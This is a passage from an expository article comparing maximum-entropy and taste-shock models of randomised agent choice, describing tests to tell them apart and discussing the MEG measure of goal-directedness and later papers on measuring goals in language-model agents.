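- The shocks are independent across actions and follow Gumbel distributions with a mean of zero and a scale of α.
- The agent sees the current shocks before choosing, but not future ones, and the observer sees none of them.
- New shocks arrive at every step. They don't depend on earlier shocks, and they don't affect where an action leads.
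- Both agents face the same rewards, dynamics and discount factor, and the taste-shock agent maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards and shocks.

Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel and independence assumptions restrictive, and say that researchers make them to keep the calculations manageable. With normally distributed shocks, for example, there is no simple formula for the choice probabilities. If the shocks average 0.577α instead of zero, the agent receives that much extra reward at every step, which can cause reward inflation when the agent can prolong the task.

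### Breaking the match

An experimenter can tell the two agents apart by preventing the taste-shock agent from using its shocks. Suppose the agent must fix a probability for each of the four actions before it enters the room, and a machine then draws the action. The taste-shock agent doesn't yet know which action it will like, so the four-action room is worth 0.5 to it and it should choose the one-action room. The four-action room is still worth 1.89 to a MaxEnt agent at α = 1, if the probabilities it submits count as its own policy.

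A test with identical actions is less decisive. Suppose a room has four buttons that all open the same box, worth 0.5. If an agent's tastes concern the contents of the box, a single shock applies to all four buttons and the agent values the room at 0.5. The MaxEnt agent values it at 1.89. But an agent whose tastes concern the buttons themselves would also value the room at 1.89, and an agent that wants random outcomes instead of random actions would value it at 0.5.

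Repeating a question helps an observer tell the two apart only if tastes last for a while. An agent with lasting tastes would tend to give the same answer twice in a row, whereas a MaxEnt agent draws a new answer each time. Lasting tastes can't explain the quick changes of answer in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, but fresh shocks to taste at each repetition could.

With an artificial agent, a researcher can also look at the training objective. An agent trained with an entropy reward should value the four-action room at more than 0.5, while one trained with only one-step regularisation should value it at 0.5. The rewards logged during training would also differ between an entropy-rewarded agent and a taste-shock agent. For an even choice among four actions at α = 1, the MaxEnt bonus is always 1.39, while the chosen action's taste shock averages 1.39 but varies with a standard deviation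 of 1.28.

Looking inside the trained agent takes more care, because a program can sample from a softmax by adding Gumbel noise to the action values and picking the action with the highest total. Finding such noise in the code therefore doesn't establish that the agent has private tastes. The researcher has to check whether the noise is part of the reward or only a way of sampling an action. The agent may also have learned something different from the training objective, so the room test is still useful when the agent's code is public.

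### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers who want to know how strongly an agent pursues a goal can treat the temperature as a nuisance parameter. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts from a utility function and uses the most random policy that achieves each possible level of expected utility. In a single choice, these are the softmax policies with every possible inverse temperature. The score is the average log probability that the best-fitting policy gives to the agent's actions, minus the average log probability under a uniform guess.

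In one example, a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time, with a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting inverse temperature is 0.693, which predicts the mouse's choices with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. Doubling the utilities halves the best-fitting inverse temperature and leaves the score unchanged.

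If the inverse temperature were fixed at 1, the scale of the utilities would matter. Doubling them would raise the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018 for a mouse that always goes to the cheese. For a mouse that goes there 80% of the time, doubling them would lower the average from −0.53 to −0.82, because the model's predictions would overstate how reliably the mouse goes to the cheese.

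MacDermott and colleagues fit the temperature so that MEG covers agents at every level of competence. MEG therefore can't distinguish a taste for randomness from incompetence. In a choice between rewards of 1 and 0, a MaxEnt agent scores 0.69 nats at α = 0.1, 0.11 at α = 1 and 0.001 at α = 10, although it pursues its own objective perfectly in all three cases. An agent that always chooses uniformly scores zero for every utility function, even if a uniform choice is what it wants. MEG can't detect that goal, because no utility function over outcomes can express an entropy bonus.

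The measure also can't always separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, the agent scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. The maximum-occupancy agent described earlier stays alive only to keep acting randomly. It would still get a positive score for a utility function that rewards survival, because it survives longer than an agent moving at random.

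In a small grid with a cliff and a goal, MacDermott and colleagues made an optimal agent take random actions between 10% and 90% of the time. As the randomness increased, the agent's scores for the true reward and for the best-fitting utility function a neural network could find both fell towards zero. They accept that the result depends on which variables the researcher measures and that examining a system's internals might avoid this problem, but they considered behavioural methods more practical at the time.

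Later papers disagree about whether either approach can work. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MEG's definition on conceptual and technical grounds, finds related problems with searching for goals inside a model, and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) is more optimistic and looks for representations of goals inside language-model agents. It argues that behaviour can identify a goal only under strong assumptions, including that the agent maximises utility perfectly and the observer can design the environments. An agent with an entropy bonus violates the assumption of perfect maximisation whenever it gives up reward to act more randomly.

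The 2026 paper also describes a measure by Tom Everitt and colleagues that accounts for an agent's capabilities. In language models, this measure gave different results from task performance alone. It could help separate mistakes from choices, since an agent that can find the better action but often takes another isn't simply incompetent. It still wouldn't show whether the agent wants to be random or has private reasons for its choice.
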